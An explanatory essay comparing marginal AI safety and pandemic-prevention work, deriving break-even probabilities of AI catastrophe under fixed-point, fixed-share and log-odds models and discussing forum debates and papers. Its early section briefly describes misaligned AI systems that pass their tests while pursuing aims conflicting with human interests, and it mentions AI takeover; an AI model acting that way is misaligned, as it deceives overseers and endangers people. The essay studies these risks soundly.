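# Break-even probabilities of AI catastrophe: when pandemic prevention does more than AI safety work

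## What is being compared

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future potential. Donors and researchers who try to prevent such events pay particular attention to AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and to pandemics, especially engineered ones. AI safety and biosecurity, the fields that work on these risks, draw on overlapping pools of money and people, so a dollar or a career that goes to one is often unavailable to the other. Where it would do more good depends partly on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and informed people disagree enormously about that probability. A break-even probability is a probability of AI catastrophe at which the next unit of work does equal good in either field. There can be more than one.

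The comparison can inform how people choose careers and how funders divide money between AI safety and pandemic prevention. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on their careers, has ranked advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics among its top problems since 2016. At Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, one person leads the grantmaking in both fields. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, against $30 million and $65 million for biosecurity. In both years, that was about $5.50 for AI for every dollar for biosecurity. For 2026, it expected the AI total to pass $1 billion and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity.

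### The two risks

The usual definition of existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*. It covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of that life's potential. Even a plague that killed 99% of people would fall outside the definition if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

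Misalignment risk, written p, is the probability that AI systems pursuing unintended goals cause such a catastrophe. As 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* explains, developers adjust trillions of internal numbers until a system's outputs look right, and then watch how it behaves. They do not write out its goals as rules, so a system could pass its tests and still have acquired aims that conflict with human interests. The definition of p excludes other ways AI could do lasting damage, such as a dictator using it to entrench power. Published statements about "AI risk" often cover more than p does. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organisation's AI ranking had mainly concerned misalignment since 2016 and that it had since recognised further problems.

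Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and contain dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Typical projects include monitoring wastewater for early warning and stockpiling protective equipment. Biological risk, written b, is the probability that a natural or engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe over the same period as p. Pandemics that people engineer with an AI system's help count towards b. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known pair of estimates, about 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over the next century.

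### The next unit of work

A donor can't fund the whole solution to either problem, only marginal work, meaning the next unit of money or labour on top of what others already spend. The good this work does may depend little on the size of the problem, so the higher risk estimate for AI, 1 in 10 against 1 in 30, is not enough reason to give everything to AI safety. Funders and researchers tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money in a crowded field usually achieves less. For this reason 80,000 Hours looks for problems where an additional person can do the most, given how society already allocates its effort.

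The standard tool for this is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, and credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with a quantitative version in late 2014. Cotton-Barratt's version gives each factor units:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
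- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

Extra money can reduce risk by the same amount in two fields even when one risk is five times larger, if that field already spends five times as much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one field faces a 10% risk and spends $1 billion a year, while another faces a 2% risk and spends $200 million. Suppose also that in both fields a 1% increase in resources removes 0.05% of the risk. An extra $10 million is a 1% increase for the first field, so it removes 0.05% of 10 percentage points, or 0.005 points. For the second field it is a 5% increase, so it removes 0.25% of 2 points, which is also 0.005 points.

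The result depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* points out that a narrow, well-chosen problem tends to rank above a broad one. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. Comparing a hand-picked part of biosecurity with the whole of AI safety can therefore favour biosecurity, and comparing a hand-picked part of AI safety with the whole of biosecurity can favour AI safety.

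### Surviving both

The example above gives equal value to a one-percentage-point reduction in either risk. This is nearly right when both risks are small, but badly wrong when one is large.

Suppose the two risks are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one catastrophe has no bearing on the chance of the other. Humanity then avoids both with probability

(1 − p)(1 − b).

With p at 10% and b at 3%, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3%. If AI safety work lowers p by Δp, that chance rises by Δp × (1 − b). If biosecurity work lowers b by Δb, it rises by Δb × (1 − p). A cut in one risk is worth more when the other is small, because preventing a terminal pandemic gains nothing in the long run if AI ends humanity's prospects anyway. The factor (1 − p) is the survival discount on biosecurity work. With p at 10%, taking one percentage point off b adds 0.90 points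 to the chance of survival. With p at 90%, it adds only 0.10. Taking one point off p adds 0.97 points in both cases, because b is still 3%.

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) generalizes this to any number of independent risks. If each dollar adds a fixed amount to the chance of surviving a given risk, the next dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio of current survival chance to the amount a dollar adds. In the paper's counterintuitive example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the chance of surviving both more than raising the 40% to 80% does, since 9% of 40% is 3.6% and 4% of 80% is only 3.2%.

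They also tested whether people recognize this. In their first experiment, 783 participants divided a hypothetical $100 million among three disasters. The participants spread the money more evenly than was optimal and gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. This is some reason to do the calculation explicitly rather than rely on intuition.

How much the correction matters depends on the level of risk. When Elga presented the work on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, one reader objected that adding up the reductions is close enough when both risks are 10% or below. Elga largely agreed. If the chances of surviving the two risks are 90% and 99%, improving the first is worth 10% more than improving the second by the same amount. If the first chance is 80% instead, the advantage is about 24%. These differences are small next to the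 uncertainty in everything else, but for someone who puts p at 90%, improving the first is worth almost ten times as much.

Comparing the risks this way also assumes that one existential catastrophe is about as bad as another. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* makes this assumption explicit, treating particular risks as different in probability but not in severity. If so, the value of humanity's future cancels out of the comparison. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, every century has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. The expected future is then worth only four times as much as one century of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand times as much if it is 0.1%. Thorstad concludes that people who believe risk will stay high should put a lower value on reducing it. This objection matters when choosing between existential risk work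 and, say, poverty relief, but it lowers the value of AI safety and biosecurity in the same proportion, so the break-even point between them doesn't change.

### Odds and log-odds

How much a unit of work lowers a risk may depend on how high the risk already is. Percentage points are an awkward scale for this, because lowering a risk from 99.9% to 99% makes survival ten times as likely but is a change of only 0.9 percentage points.

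The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. A 50% risk has odds of 1 and a 90% risk has odds of 9. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds (the natural logarithm in the figures below). They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above, and they run symmetrically in both directions without limit. Halving the odds always subtracts the same amount from the log-odds, about 0.69, but it moves the probability by very different distances:

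| Risk | Odds | Log-odds | Risk after the odds halve | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.2 | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2 | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 | 98.0% | 1.0 |

If a year of good research halves the odds of disaster, whatever they are at the start, it reduces the probability of disaster far more when that probability is 50% than when it is 1% or 99%. If the research instead removes a fixed fraction of the risk, the reduction keeps growing as the risk rises.

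### The argument over size

Much of the public argument about these two fields has taken place in forum posts and their comments. *Longtermists Should Work on AI* (simeon_c and Amber Dawn, 2022) makes an uncompromising case for AI safety work to longtermists, people who believe that most moral value lies in the future. The ideas are Siméon Campos's, and Amber Dawn Ace wrote them up. Campos argues that advanced AI will probably turn out either extremely well or extremely badly, and that no other known risk is nearly as large. Ord put the risk from AI at three times the biological risk, but Campos thinks even that overstates the biological risk, because killing nearly everyone is far easier than killing everyone and a small surviving population might recover. When asked in the comments what share of longtermists should work on AI, personal preferences aside, Campos answered at least 95%.

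Campos also wrote that the 95% figure would fail only if biological risk had more than a 5% chance of collapsing civilisation this century. Campos did not show the arithmetic, but the threshold fits another commenter's suggestion that one collapse in ten might be permanent. A tenth of 5% is 0.5%, which is a twentieth of a 10% AI risk, hence one worker in twenty. But Campos assumed linear returns for the first few thousand people, so that each newcomer achieves as much as the last. On that assumption, all twenty should go to the better field. Splitting people in proportion to risk makes sense if returns diminish logarithmically and both fields are equally tractable.

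Gideon Futerman, replying under simeon_c and Amber Dawn's post, objected that it considered only importance, not the framework's other factors. In Futerman's toy example, AI catastrophe is 100 times more likely than biological catastrophe but 10,000 times less tractable, so a unit of biosecurity work does 100 times as much good. Thomas Kwa answered that tractability rarely differs by orders of magnitude. Campos agreed that the objection would need a gap of two or three orders of magnitude, which seemed unlikely. Kwa's rule of thumb has exceptions. *ITN 201* cautions that doubling investment may solve almost none of a problem when the work people can do now reaches only a small part of it.

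Futerman is right about the structure of the argument, and the toy numbers make it look weaker than it is. Biosecurity needs an effectiveness advantage of 100 or 10,000 only if the gap in risk is that wide. On Ord's figures, AI is three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to end humanity's prospects. After the survival discount, biosecurity breaks even if its next dollar removes a little over three times as large a share of its own risk as AI safety's next dollar does. The actual size of that advantage (the effectiveness ratio, r) is still a hard empirical question, but a factor of three would not be unusual.

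Tom Shlomi made a different point in the same thread, that a person unusually well suited to nuclear policy might reduce existential risk more by working on it than by moving to AI, even if AI is the larger danger. The same goes for an experienced virologist working on pandemics, so the best cause for the average dollar may not be the best one for a particular person's career.

One forum user tried to settle such cases by putting the choice into symbols. Each field gets a risk R, the probability that it causes human extinction before 2100, and a tractability T for the person choosing. If the AI risk is around 100 times the biological one, that person should generally choose AI, unless their T for AI is close to zero or their T for biosecurity is around 1,000 times larger. The notation separates two disputes that the thread had conflated, about how big the risks are and about what a given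 person can do to reduce them. But the user suggests defining T as the expected reduction in extinction probability from specialising in that field. That quantity already depends on the size of the risk, so combining it with R counts the risk twice.

Multiplying by the risk twice can reverse the answer. Suppose the AI risk is 10% and the biological risk is 2%, and a person's career could remove either one ten-thousandth of the AI risk or one-thousandth of the biological risk. The AI career lowers the probability of extinction by 0.001 percentage points and the biosecurity career by 0.002, so biosecurity is twice as good (slightly less after the survival discount). If each figure is multiplied by its risk again, the AI career appears two and a half times as good. To avoid this, one can either compare the two reductions directly and leave R out, or define T as the fraction of the risk that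 the work removes and multiply by R once.

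## The break-even point under three assumptions about how work lowers risk

The break-even point depends on how a unit of work lowers a risk. If biological risk is 1 in 30 and biosecurity work is three times as effective as AI safety work, the break-even probability of AI catastrophe could be 68%, 10% or 9%, because "three times as effective" can mean three different things.

### The general condition

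Let the next unit of biosecurity work lower b by Δb, and the next unit of AI safety work lower p by Δp. Each cut counts only to the extent that humanity survives the other risk, so if the two risks are independent, biosecurity does more good when

Δb × (1 − p) > Δp × (1 − b).

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)(1 − b) gives a version that is easier to interpret:

Δb/(1 − b) > Δp/(1 − p).

Since 1 − b is the chance of surviving the biological risk, the left side is the proportional increase in that chance. The right side is the corresponding increase for AI. The better unit of work is therefore the one that proportionally increases the chance of surviving the risk it addresses by more.

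Ord puts p at 10% and b at 1 in 30. If a grant could cut either p by 0.10 percentage points or b by 0.12 points, spending it on AI safety would raise the chance of surviving AI from 90% to 90.10%, a proportional increase of 0.111%. Spending it on biosecurity would raise the chance of surviving pandemics from 96.67% to 96.79%, a proportional increase of 0.124%, so biosecurity is slightly better. If p were 50% and the two cuts stayed the same, the AI grant would raise the chance of surviving AI from 50% to 50.10%, a proportional increase of 0.2%, and AI safety would be clearly better.

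Other independent dangers do not affect the comparison. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes (2020) writes the total risk from independent sources as one minus the product of the chances of surviving each. Adding a third danger, such as nuclear war with probability n, therefore multiplies both sides of the condition by (1 − n), which leaves the break-even point unchanged.

Both risks affect the comparison because each lowers the value of work to reduce the other. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, counts ignoring background risk, the danger from everything except the risk someone is working on, as one of three common errors in valuing this kind of work. If p is 50% and b is 1 in 30, correcting the error halves the value of biosecurity work but lowers the value of AI safety work by only about 3%.

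The condition contains two quantities that nobody can observe, Δp and Δb. To find the break-even value of p, we must assume how the reduction from a unit of work depends on the size of the risk. Three simple assumptions are that a unit of work removes a fixed number of percentage points, that it removes a fixed share of the risk, and that it lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount. The effectiveness ratio r compares the two fields on whichever scale is assumed.

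The figures below use Ord's 1 in 30 for b. This leaves out natural pandemics, which b should also include, but Ord puts their risk at about 1 in 10,000, so adding it would only raise b from 3.33% to 3.34%.

### Fixed percentage points

The simplest assumption is that a unit of work takes the same number of percentage points off a risk however large the risk is. Elga and colleagues build their model on it, while conceding that returns usually diminish in practice. Here r is the number of points that biosecurity work takes off b for every point that the same amount of AI safety work takes off p. Replacing Δb with r × Δp turns the general condition into r × (1 − p) > 1 − b, or

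p < 1 − (1 − b)/r.

When b is 1 in 30, the break-even point is 3.3% if r is 1, 68% if r is 3, and 90% if r is 10.

The break-even point jumps from 3.3% to 68% because AI safety work gains nothing directly from a higher p under this assumption. Someone who raises their estimate from 5% to 50% still expects a unit of AI work to remove the same number of percentage points of risk. Only the survival discount favours AI work as p rises, so p must be high enough for the discount to cancel pandemic prevention's threefold advantage. At a p of about 68%, the discount is about 0.323, and three times that is about 0.97, the value of 1 − b.

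The fixed-points assumption can describe a one-off safeguard that closes a single, well-understood route to disaster. Suppose engineers can rule out one failure of AI control, and everyone agrees that this failure contributes 0.2 percentage points to p. One person may put p at 5% and another at 60% because they disagree about the other ways AI could go wrong, but both can still expect the safeguard to remove 0.2 points.

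That holds exactly only if the different failures exclude one another. If they are independent, another failure might cause a catastrophe even after the engineers close the first route, and the person at 60% considers this more likely. If the closed route alone had a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the safeguard lowers p by about 0.19 percentage points for the person at 5% and about 0.08 for the person at 60%. The safeguard raises the chance of surviving AI by the same proportion for both, so they should agree on whether it beats a given biosecurity project, even though they disagree about p.

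The fixed-points assumption also fails when p is very small, since work cannot remove more risk than there is. If r is below about 0.97, the formula wrongly puts AI safety ahead even when p is practically zero. The assumption is safest for comparing people whose estimates of p differ moderately and whose disagreement has little to do with the project in question.

### A fixed share of the risk

A unit of work might instead remove a given fraction of whatever risk there is. If AI safety work removes a share c of p, then Δp = c × p. Biosecurity work removes r times as large a share of its own risk, so Δb = r × c × b. The share c appears on both sides of the general condition and cancels, which leaves

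p/(1 − p) < r × b/(1 − b).

Biosecurity does more than AI safety work when the odds of an AI catastrophe are less than r times the odds of a biological one. A 1 in 30 risk of a biological catastrophe has odds of 1 to 29. If r is 1, the break-even odds of an AI catastrophe are also 1 to 29, a probability of 3.3%. If r is 3, they are 3 to 29, a probability of 3/32, or 9.4%. If r is 10, they are 10 to 29, a probability of 10/39, or 26%.

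These break-even points are much lower than the fixed-points results because a larger AI risk now strengthens the case for AI safety work in two ways. Each unit of AI work removes more percentage points of risk, and the survival discount on biosecurity increases.

A filter that catches one dangerous case in ten removes a tenth of the risk passing through it, whether there are many such cases or few. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three successive layers of protection of this kind. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin, response makes it less likely to become global, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone or prevent recovery. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is the product of the three probabilities of failure.

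Suppose, for illustration, that prevention fails with probability 1/2, response then fails with probability 1/3, and resilience then fails with probability 1/5. The product, b, is 1/30, or about 3.33%. Making any one layer fail a tenth less often lowers b to 3%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three. The same structure can apply to AI, where developers might test a system before release, monitor it in use and keep the ability to shut it down.

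Howes asks whether halving a risk is worth the same at every level of risk, and gets opposite answers from two simple models. If survival has a single fixed value, halving a 50% risk is worth 50 times as much as halving a 1% risk. If these are instead annual risks and the halving is permanent, the expected time until extinction rises from 2 years to 4 for the 50% risk and from 100 years to 200 for the 1% risk, so halving the smaller risk is worth 50 times as much.

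The second answer favors reducing the smaller risk because it compares two separate worlds, one facing only a 50% annual risk and the other only a 1% annual risk. A donor choosing between AI safety and biosecurity faces both risks in the same world. If both of Howes's annual risks applied at once, the larger would be the better target in this model too, since permanently halving it would add about 1.9 years to humanity's expected survival, compared with about 0.01 years for halving the smaller.

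### A fixed shift in log-odds

The assumption that work removes a fixed share of the risk can be hard to believe when the risk is high. It implies that the same work would cut p from 10% to 5% or from 90% to 45%. The first change divides the odds of catastrophe by 2.1, and the second divides them by 11. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely might doubt that a modest research programme could achieve the second.

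If each unit of work lowers the log-odds by the same small amount c, it lowers the probability by approximately c × p × (1 − p). The reduction is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%. For example, lowering the log-odds by 0.04 takes one percentage point off a 50% risk but about 0.36 points off a 10% or 90% risk.

Let biosecurity work shift its log-odds r times as far, so that Δb = r × c × b × (1 − b). The general condition becomes

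r × c × b × (1 − b) × (1 − p) > c × p × (1 − p) × (1 − b).

Nearly everything cancels, leaving

p < r × b.

When b is 1 in 30, the break-even point is 3.3% if r is 1, 10% if r is 3, and 33% if r is 10. If r is 30 or more, r × b is at least 1, so biosecurity does more than AI safety work at every value of p below 100%.

The survival discount still applies, but it cancels out of the result. A high p reduces the long-run value of biosecurity by the factor (1 − p), and under a fixed log-odds shift it also makes AI work less productive by the same factor. The result therefore depends only on the sizes of the risks.

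Research on a problem of unknown difficulty is the natural example. Nobody knows how much work it would take to make very capable AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. If the problem is easy, researchers will probably solve it without extra help, and if it is extremely hard, one more researcher is unlikely to make the difference. Extra research is most likely to change the outcome when success and failure are both realistic possibilities. The formula p × (1 − p) fits this pattern because it is largest when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

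The case for the exact formula is weaker than its neatness suggests. Howes looks for a scale on which society should be willing to spend the same amount for every equal step down in risk, and considers log-odds as a candidate. Log-odds stretch out the regions near 0% and 100%, but so do many other functions. Drawing on the statistician Paul Allison, Howes concludes that people usually choose log-odds for mathematical convenience, which is no evidence that they describe the world. Howes is also unsure whether looking for such a scale is the right approach.

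At low probabilities, the choice between the two assumptions matters little, because halving the odds of a small risk nearly halves its probability. Their results differ more as p approaches and passes 50%.

### Comparing the results

| r | Fixed percentage points | Fixed share of the risk | Fixed shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 68% | 9.4% | 10% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% | 33% |
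| 30 | 97% | 51% | Biosecurity ahead at every p |

Each entry is the break-even probability of AI catastrophe when b is 1 in 30. Biosecurity does more good than AI safety below that probability and less above it. The first row is the same throughout because, when both kinds of work are equally effective, work on the larger risk always does more good.

Because r measures something different in each column, reading across a row doesn't show that fixed percentage points are by far the most favourable assumption for biosecurity. Removing three times as many percentage points from a small risk is a much greater achievement than removing three times as large a share of it. With p at 10% and b at 1 in 30, two projects that each remove 0.01 percentage points have an r of 1 in points. The biosecurity project removes 0.3% of its risk and the AI project 0.1%, so r is 3 in shares. In log-odds it is about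 2.8.

For these two projects, the break-even point is 3.3% with an r of 1 in points, 9.4% with an r of 3 in shares, and 9.3% with an r of 2.8 in log-odds. Since p is 10%, AI safety is ahead on all three scales. The results must agree because all three conditions are versions of the general condition. Anyone who knows Δp and Δb at their own value of p can apply the general condition directly.

The choice of assumption matters when someone applies an estimate made for one value of p to another. Suppose an analyst who puts p at 10% estimates that a biosecurity grant removes 0.03 percentage points of risk, while an AI grant of the same size removes 0.01. The biosecurity grant is then about 2.8 times as good. A colleague accepts these estimates for a p of 10% but believes p is higher. How much higher p must be for the colleague to prefer the AI grant depends on the assumption.

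If the AI grant removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, the break-even probability is 68%. If both grants remove a fixed share of their risks, r is 9 and the break-even probability is 24%. If both shift the log-odds of their risks by a fixed amount, r is about 8.4 and it is 28%. So a colleague who puts p at 40% should choose biosecurity if the AI grant pays for a one-off safeguard, and AI safety if it pays for a filter or for open-ended research.

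A claim that biosecurity is "ten times as cost-effective" therefore has to specify what it measures before it can be used in one of these formulas. If it means that a dollar spent on biosecurity reduces total existential risk ten times as much, it already includes the sizes of both risks and the survival discount, and no further calculation is needed. If it means that a dollar removes ten times as large a share of biological risk as it would of AI risk, the comparison still depends on p.

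The two fields also need not follow the same rule. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a contest in criticising influential texts, argues that we should lower our expectations of how tractable AI risk is because nobody has a precise account of how the problem would unfold. It contrasts this with biological risk, which scientists understand fairly well and where the main obstacles are engineering, regulation and policy. It also criticises Ord for putting great effort into estimating probabilities and hardly any into estimating tractability, so a reader can take p and b from the book but has to find r elsewhere.

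If that contrast is right, it is reasonable to use a log-odds shift for AI safety and a fixed share for biosecurity. Biosecurity then does more than AI safety work when p is below r × b/(1 − b). The break-even points are 3.4%, 10.3% and 34% for an r of 1, 3 and 10, almost the same as when both fields follow the log-odds rule. The choice of rule makes little difference for biosecurity because the two give nearly the same results for a risk as small as 1 in 30, but it matters more for AI, where estimates of p are much higher.

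The value of b is uncertain too. Ord warned that each of the estimates in *The Precipice* could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even this may understate the uncertainty. An error of a factor of three would put b anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. Across that range, with r at 3, the break-even rises only from 67% to 70% under fixed points, but from 3.3% to 25% under a fixed share and from 3.3% to 30% under a log-odds shift. Anyone who expects either of the last two assumptions to hold needs a good estimate of b nearly as much as a good estimate of p.

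Successful biosecurity work has a similar effect, because lowering b also lowers the break-even point under those two assumptions. If r stayed at 10 while b fell from 1 in 30 to 1 in 60, the log-odds break-even would fall from 33% to 17%. Every figure in the table applies to the next unit of work at today's level of risk, and a large enough programme would change those figures as it progressed.

### Why a large risk counts for more than its size

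Ord covers the underlying mathematics of how separate risks combine in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. If one risk is twice as large as another, removing it can be more than twice as important. According to Elga, Ord also notes there that this effect is very small when all the risks are close to zero.

Complete elimination is the easiest case to work out. Eliminating p raises the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by p × (1 − b), and eliminating b raises it by b × (1 − p). The first gain divided by the second equals the odds of the first risk divided by the odds of the second, so this ratio of odds is the right measure of relative importance. It is further from 1 than the ratio of the probabilities, unless the two risks are equally likely.

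Suppose one risk has a 90% chance of happening and an independent risk has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 91%. Eliminating the 10% risk lowers this to 90%, a gain of one percentage point, while eliminating the 90% risk lowers it to 10%, a gain of 81 points. Removing the larger risk is therefore 81 times as important, although it is only nine times as likely to happen. The factor of 81 is the ratio of the two risks' odds, which are 9 and 1/9.

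Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics are far from this extreme. On his estimates, the AI risk is three times as large as the biological one and about 3.2 times as important to eliminate. If p is 50%, the AI risk is 15 times as large and 29 times as important to eliminate. At 90%, it is 27 times as large and 261 times as important.

These multiples assume complete elimination, which removes 100% of each risk, so they apply to marginal work only when it also removes a fixed share of each risk. For someone with a p of 90%, the next dollar for AI safety does 261 times as much good as one for pandemic prevention only under that assumption. It does 27 times as much if it pays for research that shifts the log-odds and r is 1, and about 10 times as much if it removes a fixed number of percentage points.

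### A lower break-even point and no upper one

The advantage of AI safety over biosecurity can also be written as the good done by the next unit of AI work divided by the good done by the next unit of biosecurity work. From the general condition, this ratio is (1 − b)/(r × (1 − p)) under fixed points, (odds of p)/(r × odds of b) under a fixed share, and p/(r × b) under a log-odds shift. The table gives the ratio with b at 1 in 30 and r at 1. For any other r, the ratio is the table entry divided by r.

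| p | Fixed percentage points | Fixed share of the risk | Fixed shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 1.07 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 29 | 15 |
| 90% | 9.7 | 261 | 27 |
| 99% | 97 | 2,871 | 29.7 |

In every column, the ratio rises with p, so once it passes 1, it stays above 1 at any higher p. All three assumptions therefore allow a break-even point below which biosecurity does more good, but none allows a second, higher point above which biosecurity does more good again. A person who favours AI safety at a p of 20% cannot use any of these formulas to justify switching to biosecurity at a p of 95%.

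The columns rise at very different speeds. Under fixed points and fixed shares, AI safety's relative advantage grows without limit as p approaches 1, because the value of biosecurity work falls towards zero while AI work still removes a meaningful amount of risk. Under a log-odds shift, the advantage levels off just below 30/r, because the value of both kinds of work falls towards zero at the same rate. An r of 30 is therefore enough to put biosecurity ahead at every value of p.

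An upper break-even point could exist only if the effectiveness of AI safety work fell faster than (1 − p) as p rose. As p rises from 90% to 99%, the survival discount cuts the value of biosecurity work by a factor of ten. Biosecurity work would become more valuable relative to AI safety work over that range only if the number of percentage points of risk that a unit of AI safety work removes fell by more than a factor of ten.

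## Why AI safety's lead shrinks at both very low and very high estimates

When p, the probability of AI catastrophe, is high, raising it further increases the ratio of the good done by AI safety work to the good done by biosecurity work, but shrinks the difference between them. Suppose that work in each field shifts the log-odds of its risk by a fixed amount, that this shift is three times as large for biosecurity, and that biological risk is 1 in 30. AI safety work then does 5.5 times as much good as biosecurity work when p is 55%, and 9.9 times as much when p is 99%. Yet the difference, which is the good lost by choosing the wrong field, is about 23 times smaller at 99% than at 55%, because neither kind of work achieves much when AI catastrophe is that likely.

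### The difference and the ratio

If a unit of AI work lowers the log-odds of an AI catastrophe by a small amount c, the good it does minus the good done by a unit of biosecurity work is

c × (1 − b) × (1 − p)(p − r × b).

For a given b and c, the difference is therefore proportional to (1 − p)(p − r × b). It is zero at the break-even point, p = r × b, peaks halfway between that point and 100%, at (1 + r × b)/2, and returns to zero as p nears 1. The ratio, p/(r × b), rises throughout. With b at 1 in 30 and r at 3, and with good done measured in units of c × (1 − b), the figures are:

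| p | Good done by AI work | Good done by biosecurity work | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.099 | −0.09 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 55% | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.20 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 9.9 |

If c is 0.01, AI safety's lead in the probability of survival peaks at about 0.2 percentage points and is less than 0.01 points when p is 99%.

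AI safety's lead shrinks at the two ends for different reasons. At a 10% probability of AI catastrophe, AI safety work does less than half as much good as at 30%, while pandemic prevention keeps most of its value because humanity will probably survive AI. At 99%, a small shift in the log-odds hardly changes the probability of catastrophe, so AI safety work does as little good as at 1%. Pandemic prevention does even less, because its value is discounted by the small chance that humanity survives AI.

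A donor who puts p at 99% should still choose AI safety unless a biosecurity project is almost ten times as good as the typical one. But the wrong choice would make little difference.

AI safety's lead shrinks at high estimates if we assume the log-odds rule. If work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points or a fixed share of the risk, the difference keeps growing along with the ratio, and people with the highest estimates have the most at stake in the choice.

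A forum exchange about AI takeover shows how much the rule matters. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) urged people to prepare for many consequences of rapid AI progress besides takeover. Greg Colbourn objected in the comments that takeover was the default outcome and outweighed everything else. Moorhouse replied by comparing someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If tractability and neglectedness are equal, the first person should consider takeover work 60 times as important as the second does, and all other work about 0.4 times as important (40/99). Colbourn, whose own estimate was about 90%, repeated the calculation with that figure and got 90 times and 0.1 times.

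Those figures assume that work removes a fixed share of the risk. Under the log-odds rule, the person who puts the risk at 60% should value takeover work only 24 times as highly as the person at 1% does, and Colbourn, at 90%, only nine times as highly. Colbourn should still have the strongest preference for takeover work over other work, because the survival discount on other work is so steep at 90%.

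People also find ratios hard to use. In a second experiment, Elga and colleagues told some participants how many times higher the chance of surviving a risk would be if the whole budget were spent on it. This did not improve their allocations, and 59% of the group failed an attention check, compared with 35% in the original experiment. The researchers suggest instead showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total existential risk. A funder who put p at 99% would then see nearly the same total risk on every budget.

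Another advantage of differences is that they can be averaged across scenarios. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a p of 1%, or extremely dangerous, with a p of 99%. If AI work shifts the log-odds by the same small amount in either scenario, it does 0.0099 units of good in both. Biosecurity work does 0.099 units in the safe scenario and 0.001 in the dangerous one, an average of 0.05, which is about five times as much good as AI work does. Putting the overall estimate of 50% into the formula would wrongly make AI work five times as good as biosecurity work, and so would averaging the ratios of AI work's good to biosecurity work's in the two scenarios, 0.1 and 9.9.

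A single figure of 50% can therefore hide the belief that matters most. The forum post *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)* cites similar advice from a writer called Froolow, who recommends that funders prepare separate strategies for high-risk and low-risk worlds instead of one for a middling risk.

### Leaving out the survival discount

An analyst who forgets the survival discount, or rejects it, treats a percentage point off either risk as equally valuable. Under the log-odds rule, that analyst prefers AI work when

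p(1 − p) > r × b(1 − b).

The left side has the same value at 20% as at 80%, so every break-even point below 50% has a twin equally far above it. AI work is ahead only between the two. With b at 1 in 30, the range narrows quickly as r rises:

| r | AI work ahead when p is between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% and 96.7% |
| 3 | 11% and 89% |
| 5 | 20% and 80% |
| 7 | 34% and 66% |

Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, AI work is not ahead anywhere once r passes about 7.8.

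The most pessimistic people would be mistaken to fund biosecurity for this reason if they believe that all the value at stake lies in the long future. With p at 95% and r at 3, biosecurity work appears about twice as good as AI work without the discount, but AI work is 9.5 times as good once the discount is included. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note on when to spend money on AI risk, applies the same discount to work that improves futures without AI takeover, weighting its value by the probability of avoiding takeover.

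People who value the lives saved before any AI catastrophe for their own sake can reasonably leave the discount out. If a pandemic would have killed everyone in 2035 and AI would do so in 2060, preventing the pandemic still gives billions of people up to 25 more years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably count most of that benefit, whatever AI does later.

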